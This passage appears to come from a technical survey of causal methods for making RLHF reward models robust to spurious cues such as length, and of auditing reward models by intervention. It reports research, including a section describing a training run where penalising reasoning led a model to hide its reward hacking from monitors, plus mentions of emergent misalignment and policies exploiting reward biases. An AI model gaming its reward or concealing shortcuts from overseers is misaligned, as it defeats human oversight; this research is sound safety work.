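A second theorem uses several raters instead of S. It assumes that each rater's reward is linear in the hidden variables, that every rater responds to all the wanted variables, and that no unwanted variable influences every rater. The wanted variables are then the ones that all the raters respond to. Ng and colleagues state that if all raters responded to some spurious factor, it would be indistinguishable from a true cause. In the PRISM ratings described earlier, most people seemed to prefer longer responses, which is close to the case the theorem excludes.

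Their text experiments used small language models and compared only the version that receives S with the penalty of Wang and colleagues. When the frequency of a planted phrase changed between training and test, the worst accuracy was 63% for their method, 54% for the penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model. When the association between a concept and positive reviews changed, the worst accuracies were 60%, 34% and 31%. Random scoring got 49% in both tests, so their method's worst accuracy was only 14 and 11 points better than random.

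### Pairs of answers written by a language model

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start instead from the qualities that should determine an answer's score, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to name these qualities and then rewrite answers from the training data, improving or damaging one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better of the two versions of each answer.

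Rewriting an answer to be clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs alone could teach the reward model to like length. Crome therefore also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest when the scores are equal. A reward model that favours long answers to any question will do badly on these pairs. But a model could satisfy them by checking relevance first. A score of zero for irrelevant answers and C + 0.5L for relevant ones would fit every tie and keep the whole preference for length. The original human comparisons stay in the training data too, so they continue to teach that preference.

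The language model's assessment of quality determines which attributes are wanted and which are unwanted. Designers therefore don't have to list every unwanted attribute, and the language model may list citation accuracy as a quality even if raters never checked citations. But it could also list thoroughness and so make the reward depend on length again.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the pairs. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial comparisons across unrelated prompts. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The reward models in the second column take both answers as input together, and those in the third score each answer separately.

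| Training method, Gemma-2-9B | Answers judged together | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 85.5% |

Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. When the models scored answers separately, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). Crome also did better on average with two other base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

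The reWordBench benchmark changes inputs in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better than the other two methods on 21 of the 23 changes, although its training had not targeted any of them. But much of the sensitivity to wording remained, since Crome's accuracy was still about 20% lower, in relative terms, than on the original benchmark, compared with a drop of about 22% for RRM.

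The tests of behaviour under optimisation used best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. With 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. The responses Crome chose also complied with harmful requests less often than the ordinary model's, and refused harmless requests at a similar rate.

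Removing the tied pairs lowered performance on both benchmarks. Ties on unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. Ties in which the language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content, while keeping the worse answer's style, worked best on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues note that such rewrites never match the content perfectly, and that paraphrasing can accidentally change it. Generating the text with the smaller Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini still gave 85.2% on RewardBench, against 82.5% for RRM, so the gains do not depend on one especially capable model.

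They also prove that, in an idealised model, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of unwanted attributes. The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a wanted quality never changes an unwanted attribute. Their reason for adding ties contradicts the second assumption, since improving clarity can add length.

### Splitting the representation in two

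Nobody names any attribute in CausalRM, the method of Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers h, and an encoder compresses h into two shorter lists, a "causal" part z₁ and a "non-causal" part z₂. Training balances several aims:

- A reward head predicts the preferred answer from z₁ alone.
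- A decoder reconstructs h from z₁ and z₂ together.
- A second head tries to predict the preferred answer from z₂, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
- A penalty limits how much information each part can carry.

So the preference labels determine the division, which makes this a poor way to exclude an unwanted cause. In the rating example, length helps predict the rating, so the second head would succeed if length stayed in z₂. Training therefore pushes the encoder to remove length from z₂, but reconstructing h still requires it, so it must go in z₁. The limit on information can remove features that add little to prediction, whether or not the designers want them. With enough data, the ideal reward head would use length exactly as the raters do.

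Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, but the proof assumes conditions that differ from those in which they train CausalRM. It assumes several environments that differ only in their spurious factors, and a learned representation that has the same distribution in every environment. The training objective doesn't use environments, so it doesn't enforce matching distributions. The proof also assumes that the labels depend only on the wanted factors. If raters respond to length, then length is one of the causal factors that the theorem identifies.

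The method nevertheless worked well in the experiments. For the mathematics experiments, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They compared CausalRM with ordinary training, with InfoRM, which compresses everything into one list, and with GoalRM, which learns to represent how well an answer is progressing towards its goal. The table gives the reward models' average accuracy and the share of final answers that were correct after reinforcement learning.

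| Reward model | Preferences, familiar sources | Preferences, new sources | Policy, familiar sources | Policy, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM's reward model was less than two points worse than the ordinary one at predicting preferences, but the policy trained with it failed badly. Many of the policy's answers lacked a final result in the required format. Accuracy on preferences clearly did not predict the results of optimisation here.

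Mathematics is a favourable setting for CausalRM because the label records whether the solution is correct, which is what the designers want. Length can only be a correlate of correctness here. The standard deviation of CausalRM's average score across length bins was 0.03, compared with 0.09 when the researchers named length and used the MMD penalty. When they edited only a solution's final answer, changing it from right to wrong, CausalRM's score fell 86.1% of the time and the ordinary model's score fell 65.0% of the time. This edit changes correctness and almost nothing else, which is unusual for text.

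The dialogue experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and human labels from HH-RLHF. After reinforcement learning, the CausalRM policy beat the ordinary one in 54.8% of comparisons on familiar kinds of prompt and lost in 12.1%, as judged by a language model. Its advantage over GoalRM was smaller, and half of those comparisons were ties on prompts from new sources. Two other judges gave similar rankings.

All the components seem to matter. In mathematics, merging the two parts lowered accuracy on familiar sources by 4.0 points, removing the second head lowered it by 3.1, and removing both limits on information lowered it by 9.7. Removing the second head also raised the score's variation with length from 0.03 to 0.13. The stated objective does not explain why that head should make the score less sensitive to length, so the improvement may come from another effect of the training.

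### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, define the wanted part of an answer by its relation to the prompt. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to take an answer and reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt. If the answer addresses the request, this should be easier. The reconstruction error s then enters the reward model's loss:

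−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k [s(chosen) − s(rejected)] )

Lu and colleagues show that the resulting reward equals the ordinary learned reward minus k × s. An answer therefore gets a lower score when the decoder recovers the prompt from it less well.

The decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Answers to the same prompt should share its intent, while their stylistic differences average out. The proof assumes that intent and style add separately to an answer's representation, and that style is independent of the prompt. But some prompts ask for essays and others for one-line answers, so length can depend on the prompt. This may be an advantage, because length is then a legitimate part of the answer.

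In a test on 300 preference pairs, the decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. With one answer per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and using 80,000 such prompts raised it only to 83.3%, so having several answers to each prompt helped more than having more prompts. But when the decoder was used to compare answers that people had chosen and rejected, the chosen answer had the lower error only 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the error adds information that human labels lack. It also makes the error a poor measure of quality by itself, since a wrong answer can reveal the question as well as a right one. In one of their examples, the original answer wrongly says that some places call tacos burritos, but it still gets a lower error than its more enthusiastic rewrite.

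They trained reward models on 70,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. For the larger model, the results on RewardBench were:

| Training method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

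The gain is 3.6 points over ordinary training, but only 0.9 over RRM. For the smaller model, RRM was more accurate over all pairs, at 75.5% against 74.5%. Lu and colleagues compared values of k on RewardBench and reported results for the best ones, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

The prompt is an imperfect source for what designers want, as safety examples show. A refusal may contain little information about the harmful request, so the decoder recovers the request poorly and the reward falls. To limit this, the researchers switch off the extra term when the decoder's error on the chosen answer exceeds its error on the rejected one by more than a threshold, which affected about 7% of the training data. Without a working threshold, the smaller model's safety accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 65.7%.

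To test sensitivity to length, Lu and colleagues compared long and short rewrites of the same answer. A preference rate of 50% means indifference, and the rate moved from 24.6% with ordinary training to 48.0% with CARP. The reward model preferred a long answer that stayed on topic to one that drifted in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%. When the larger model picked the best of eight answers, the win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 41.0%, while the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

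Lu and colleagues did not train a policy against this reward. A policy could probably raise its score by restating the question at the start of every answer, which would make the prompt easy to recover without improving the answer.

### Biases that nobody listed

The two teams described earlier had the same ratings but intended different rewards. Causal rewards and the method of Ng and colleagues could give them different reward models, because only one team would name length as unwanted. To get different reward models from Crome, the teams would have to give the language model different instructions about quality. CausalRM and CARP would give both teams the same reward, because neither has an input for what the team wants.

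The methods can still be useful to a team whose aims match their assumptions. The evidence that they reduce reliance on known biases is fairly consistent, and for causal rewards and CausalRM it includes policies trained by reinforcement learning. A bias that the designers did not anticipate is a harder test, and Crome's results on reWordBench are one example. In 2026, Yang and colleagues ran another such test by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected dialogue answers, without giving CausalRM a label for the phrase. On test data where the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data, while an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. CausalRM reached 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty, which was given the phrase as a named attribute.

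This is good evidence of robustness to an unlisted cue, but the cue was again an effect of the label, added after people had chosen. Neither this cue nor the changes in reWordBench had influenced the human raters. To test for unwanted causes, researchers would need to choose a property that raters have been shown to like and designers reject, leave it out of the method's instructions, and check whether the trained reward still responds to it.

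Another approach is to look first for biases that are not already on a list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six candidate patterns that a policy might exploit. It then compared training on data built to counter those patterns with training on an equal amount of general preference data, and found the patterns useful for reducing bias. However, training against the identified patterns does not test protection against biases that the search missed.

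A reward model can also do well on altered data while making a new mistake. The benchmark RM-Bench has a hard part, where the better answer has the plainer style, and an easy part, where it has the more attractive one. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results in which many reward models scored close to chance on the hard part. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections consistently gained accuracy on the hard part and lost it on the easy part. A reward that had learned to penalize attractive style would show the same pattern, as would C − 0.4L in the rating example if the attribute were length. The paper's own method, which adjusts the reward model when it scores answers, largely avoided this loss.

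A correction may work as intended but barely improve a reward model's choice of answers. Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with length from the internal representations of five reward models. Among 64 answers to the same mathematics question, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of questions for which the top-scoring answer was correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

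## Using causal selection to oversee trained models

A reward model and its training labels may depend on different features, so someone deciding whether a finished model is fit to use can ask what each depends on. In the rating example, the labels depend on length, but a reward model that holds length constant when it scores answers does not. A reward model trained on the full records depends on the badge, even though the labels do not.

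Causal selection analyzes the labels, so it can show that raters respond to length, but not whether a particular network has learned to do the same. To find that out, an overseer has to intervene on the model by changing one property of an answer, or one feature inside the network, and checking whether the score changes. In one respect this is easier than finding causes in a dataset, because a reward model's score depends only on the text it receives. No hidden common cause can confound the result, and the overseer can repeat the experiment as often as necessary.

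Neither kind of result shows that anything is wrong. If the labels and the model both depend on length, that suits a team that wanted thorough answers but not one that wanted only correctness. The overseer therefore needs a written specification of what should and should not change the score. For the second team, it might require the score to rise with correctness and stay the same when only length or formatting changes.

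### Readable features of preference data

A search for causes of the labels needs a list of candidate features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, build the list from the data:

1. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a few active features at a time. It learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair of answers.
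3. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strongly active. They keep the feature only if the description also predicts its activity on other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

On LMArena, a site where users choose between chatbots' answers, headings, lists and similar formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. Across seven datasets, readable features like these predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. Since guessing gives 0.5, the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

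Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed the 47 features that significantly predicted choices in five of the datasets. They found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. Separately, 60.4% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being explained, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. These checks show that people can understand the descriptions, but not that the features cause the choices, which Movva and colleagues state they can't be sure of.

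One of their findings shows why the difference matters. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, the reason seemed to be that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. An overseer who read only the feature's name would be judging sustainability, when the raters were probably objecting to irrelevance. A reward model could likewise learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

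Pooling datasets can also hide a cause. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, so the effects could cancel in a mixture of the three, and a search might miss them.

The method is better at finding unwanted causes than at confirming wanted ones. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. In the rating example, their method might well find formatting but miss correctness, the one input the designers want.

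They also show how an overseer can act on a finding. In many LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strong, users voted for an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, overriding what users apparently preferred, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not change significantly.

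Some labels hardly express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes raters who rely on superficial features when short of time, or who pick an answer only because the form requires one. It recommends adding an "unsure" option and recording how often raters use it. If a feature's causal effect appears mainly in hurried or unsure ratings, that feature is a weak guide to what those raters value.

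The same feature can also mean different things in different datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted conversations by whether the user's claims were valid. HH-RLHF had a larger share of valid claims, and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) had more invalid ones. Agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery, so a feature described as "agrees with the user" would need to be judged differently in each dataset.

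### Testing a reward model by rewriting answers twice

Comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short answers may not reveal to an overseer whether the model responds to length, because the answers may also differ in other ways. They may also come from different prompts, and as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt doesn't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

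*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) keeps the prompt fixed, uses a language model to rewrite an answer with instructions to change only one attribute, and compares the scores before and after. However, the language model also changes other things. In one example, a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typing errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. If the first letter were treated as the only change, starting with a vowel would appear to lower the score by two points.

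Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel, the errors stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, which is surely right. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimate is

r(attribute removed, then restored) − r(attribute removed)

and for an answer that lacks it,

r(attribute added) − r(attribute added, then removed)

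RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

Suppose half of all reviews begin with a vowel, each of these has errors that lower its score by two points, and the other reviews have no errors. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of −2 for starting with a vowel. A single rewrite gives −2 for the reviews with errors and 0 for the rest, an average of −1. Rewriting twice gives 0 for every review.

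Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score separately from the attribute. Correcting typing errors fits the first condition well. That condition is harder to meet when the attribute is length, because a language model usually lengthens an answer by adding explanation and shortens it by removing some. In one of their samples, the model lengthened a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives by explaining each item. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel that difference, so the measured effect of length probably includes the effect of detail.

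They tested RATE in cases where the true effect was almost certainly close to zero. As they added more errors to reviews that began with a vowel, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the vowel's effect, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model, because length should hardly affect its output, and made positive reviews increasingly long relative to negative ones. The simple comparison gave a growing estimate of length's effect, the single rewrite's estimate drifted below zero, and RATE's again stayed close to zero.

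On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for the effect of sentiment. One of these models was developed to correct biases in another, including a bias towards length. RATE's estimates show a smaller improvement than the simple comparison does, and suggest that the correction taught the model to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from how people measured it.

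That conclusion concerns the size of the effect of making a typical answer longer. It is compatible with Singhal and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning more than doubled answer length, since a policy can exploit a small effect many times. Reber and colleagues did not train policies, and they note that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivities relate to the resulting policy's behaviour.

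The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice, but it requires an attribute that makes sense for every answer. Neutral questions have no clear sentiment, and when GPT-4o had to rewrite one in a negative tone, the result asked about folding clothes so that they were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues judged the quality of rewrites by reading them, so this step also relies on human judgement.

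### Flagging inputs that shift between environments

RATE needs the overseer to name an attribute. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, instead score every input of a trained model, using data from at least three environments. They replace an input's value with one drawn from a reference environment and record how much the prediction changes on average. They repeat this for each of the other environments and compute

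variance of these changes / (mean of these changes)²

A score of zero marks the input as causal, and a positive score marks it as spurious. This rule assumes that environments differ mainly in their spurious inputs, such as the calibration of hospital equipment, while the causes have the same distribution everywhere. That assumption is stronger than ICP's, since ICP allows the causes to vary and needs them to.

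For a linear model, the average change equals the size of the input's weight times the average distance between the input's values in the two environments. The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so it cancels. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the score can detect a spurious input with a small weight. But the score is also the same whether the model relies on the input heavily or hardly at all, and an overseer could compute it from the data without the model. If three sections of the rating site attracted contributors of different expertise, so that only correctness differed between sections, the score would flag correctness but not length.

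In simulations that met its assumptions, the method perfectly separated causal from spurious inputs when there were at least five environments and shifts of at least one standard deviation. It failed when every environment was equally far from the reference.

The results on real data are much weaker. In bicycle hire data, Vlontzos and colleagues treated eight of the 12 inputs as causes, based on domain knowledge. The best versions of the method had an average precision of 0.75 among the seven inputs ranked most causal, while random ranking would average 0.67. They report that a significance test classified 10 of the 12 inputs correctly, but in the same sentence they report four false negatives, which would leave eight correct, the same number as calling every input a cause. Temperature, one of the eight causes, differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments, which breaks the assumption that causes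 don't shift. On wine data, where six of 11 inputs were causes, precision ranged from 0.50 to 0.57, about what random ranking would achieve.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

An overseer can also intervene inside the network. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Because gender and profession matched perfectly, no selection method could have chosen between them from those labels.

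Sparse autoencoders split the activity of the underlying language model into features. The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would affect the classifier, and found 67 that mattered. They read passages in which each feature was active, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and set those 55 to zero. The table shows the results on test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often the output matched the person's gender; 50% would mean the classifier did not rely on gender.

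| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels on balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

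Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with extra labels, and after retraining, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues argue that a signal is a problem if nobody meant the classifier to use it, even if it predicts the labels well. Their method therefore has a person decide which features to keep, based on their idea of the task.

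It was an easy test of that judgement, though. The researchers who judged the features had also built the dataset and knew that gender was the unwanted signal. Crowdworkers rated the features as more interpretable than individual neurons, but did not judge which were relevant. Gender and profession are also easier to tell apart than length and thoroughness, and the language model had only 70 million parameters. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variance in the network's activity unexplained, and a person can't review what they missed.

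*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies similar features to a reward model. GPT-4o describes each feature, and the researchers classify it as positive or negative by its correlation with human preference labels. Because this correlation is with the labels, an overseer would still have to switch a feature off and see whether the scores change to find out whether the reward model uses it.

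The effect of removing a feature may not last if training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task also starts to behave badly elsewhere. Preventing a fixed set of internal features from growing stronger during fine-tuning reduced the problem by up to 95%, but the bad behaviour returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. A reward model that developers keep updating with new ratings could relearn to depend on length in the same way, so the overseer would have to repeat the test after each update.

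### Why stated reasons are not enough

Asking a model why it did something, or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, is simpler than causal selection but can mislead. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts the designers did not want) became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.

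The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

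An overseer who counted mentions would have thought the model was improving. The evidence comes from one small run and concerns a policy, but a reward model that explains its scores could develop the same fault if training penalised certain explanations. A model's stated reasons, like those that human raters give, can suggest which attributes to test, but they don't measure how much the model depends on each one.

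### An audit of the rating example

Suppose the site has trained several reward models on its records and wants to know which of them depend only on correctness. As in an earlier variant of the example, longer answers tend to be more correct, with a covariance of 0.4 between the two. The audit has four steps:

1. *Discovery.* The overseer excludes the badge because it comes after the rating. A blanket search over the other inputs returns correctness and length.
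2. *Judgement.* The overseer compares this list with the specification and strikes out length.
3. *New answers.* Writers, or a language model, produce pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ in length but are equally correct. In some pairs only the length differs, and in others formatting increases along with it, as it usually does. The writers also produce pairs that differ only in correctness. People who can judge correctness check all the pairs.
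4. *Test.* Each reward model scores the pairs, and the overseer compares the differences in score with the specification.

The site's raters have no part in the last two steps, because their choices would reveal nothing about the models.

The table shows the results for four reward models. The second column gives the slope of the score on length in the old records, which is what the overseer would see without new answers.

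| Reward model | Slope on length, old records | Length + 1, formatting fixed | Length + 1, formatting + 1 | Correctness + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C + 0.5L (copies the raters) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.11C + 0.23M (fitted without length) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.11 |
| C − 0.4L (penalised until unrelated to length) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1 |
| C (fitted with length, which is then held constant) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

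An overseer relying on the old records would choose the wrong model. In those records, the intended reward, C, seems to favour length because longer answers are more often correct, while the model that penalises length seems unbiased. The new pairs show that C does not favour length and that the other model is biased against it.

The model fitted without length passes the length test when formatting stays fixed, because it has no direct access to length. It fails when formatting changes too, because it uses formatting as a stand-in for length. The last column matters because a model that gave every answer the same score would pass both length tests.

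The test does not need many pairs. If the effect of added length varied between answers with a standard deviation of 1, 400 pairs would measure the average effect with a standard error of 0.05, small enough to detect the weakest violation in the table. The overseer should also look at each kind of prompt separately, because opposite effects can cancel in the average. For example, a model that adds half a point for length on technical prompts and subtracts half a point on an equal number of other prompts would have an average effect of zero.

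If a model fails, the developers can retrain it with one of the methods described earlier and repeat the test with new pairs. Reusing the old pairs would make it hard to tell whether the model had stopped responding to length or had only learned to handle those particular answers. To test a policy, the overseer would change what the policy observes and check whether its actions change. The earlier searches over input masks did something similar, but used an expert's answers or a measured reward to decide which inputs to keep.

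### What the audit misses

Suppose the raters also like a confident tone, T, which nobody recorded, so that the ratings follow C + 0.5L + 0.5T. The blanket search can't return T, the overseer can't remove it, and none of the new pairs varies it deliberately. A reward model that scores C + 0.5T would get the same results as the intended reward in all three tests. If the writers happened to sound more confident in their longer answers, the tests would show an effect, but the overseer would attribute it to length and correct the wrong thing.

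Movva and colleagues' method might reveal T, because it doesn't start from a list. But its features left about a third of the predictable part of raters' choices unexplained. They also describe only how answers in the dataset differ. If every answer were equally confident, the data wouldn't show how raters respond to confidence, and training would leave the reward model's response to it arbitrary. A policy could still learn that a different tone raised its score.

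The size of an effect in the audit can also predict its harm poorly, as with the small weight on joint speed in the Reacher experiments of Tien and colleagues. The audit's pairs also cover only the kinds of answers that their writers thought of. For example, the feeding robot's reward would have passed any test with the spoon in front of the face. Overseers can reduce both problems by training a policy against the reward, collecting the answers it produces, and running the same tests on them.

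The audit can cover inputs that the raters ignored, such as citation accuracy, only if the specification includes them. To test whether the score depends on citation accuracy, the overseer replaces a genuine citation with an invented one, changes nothing else, and checks whether the score falls.
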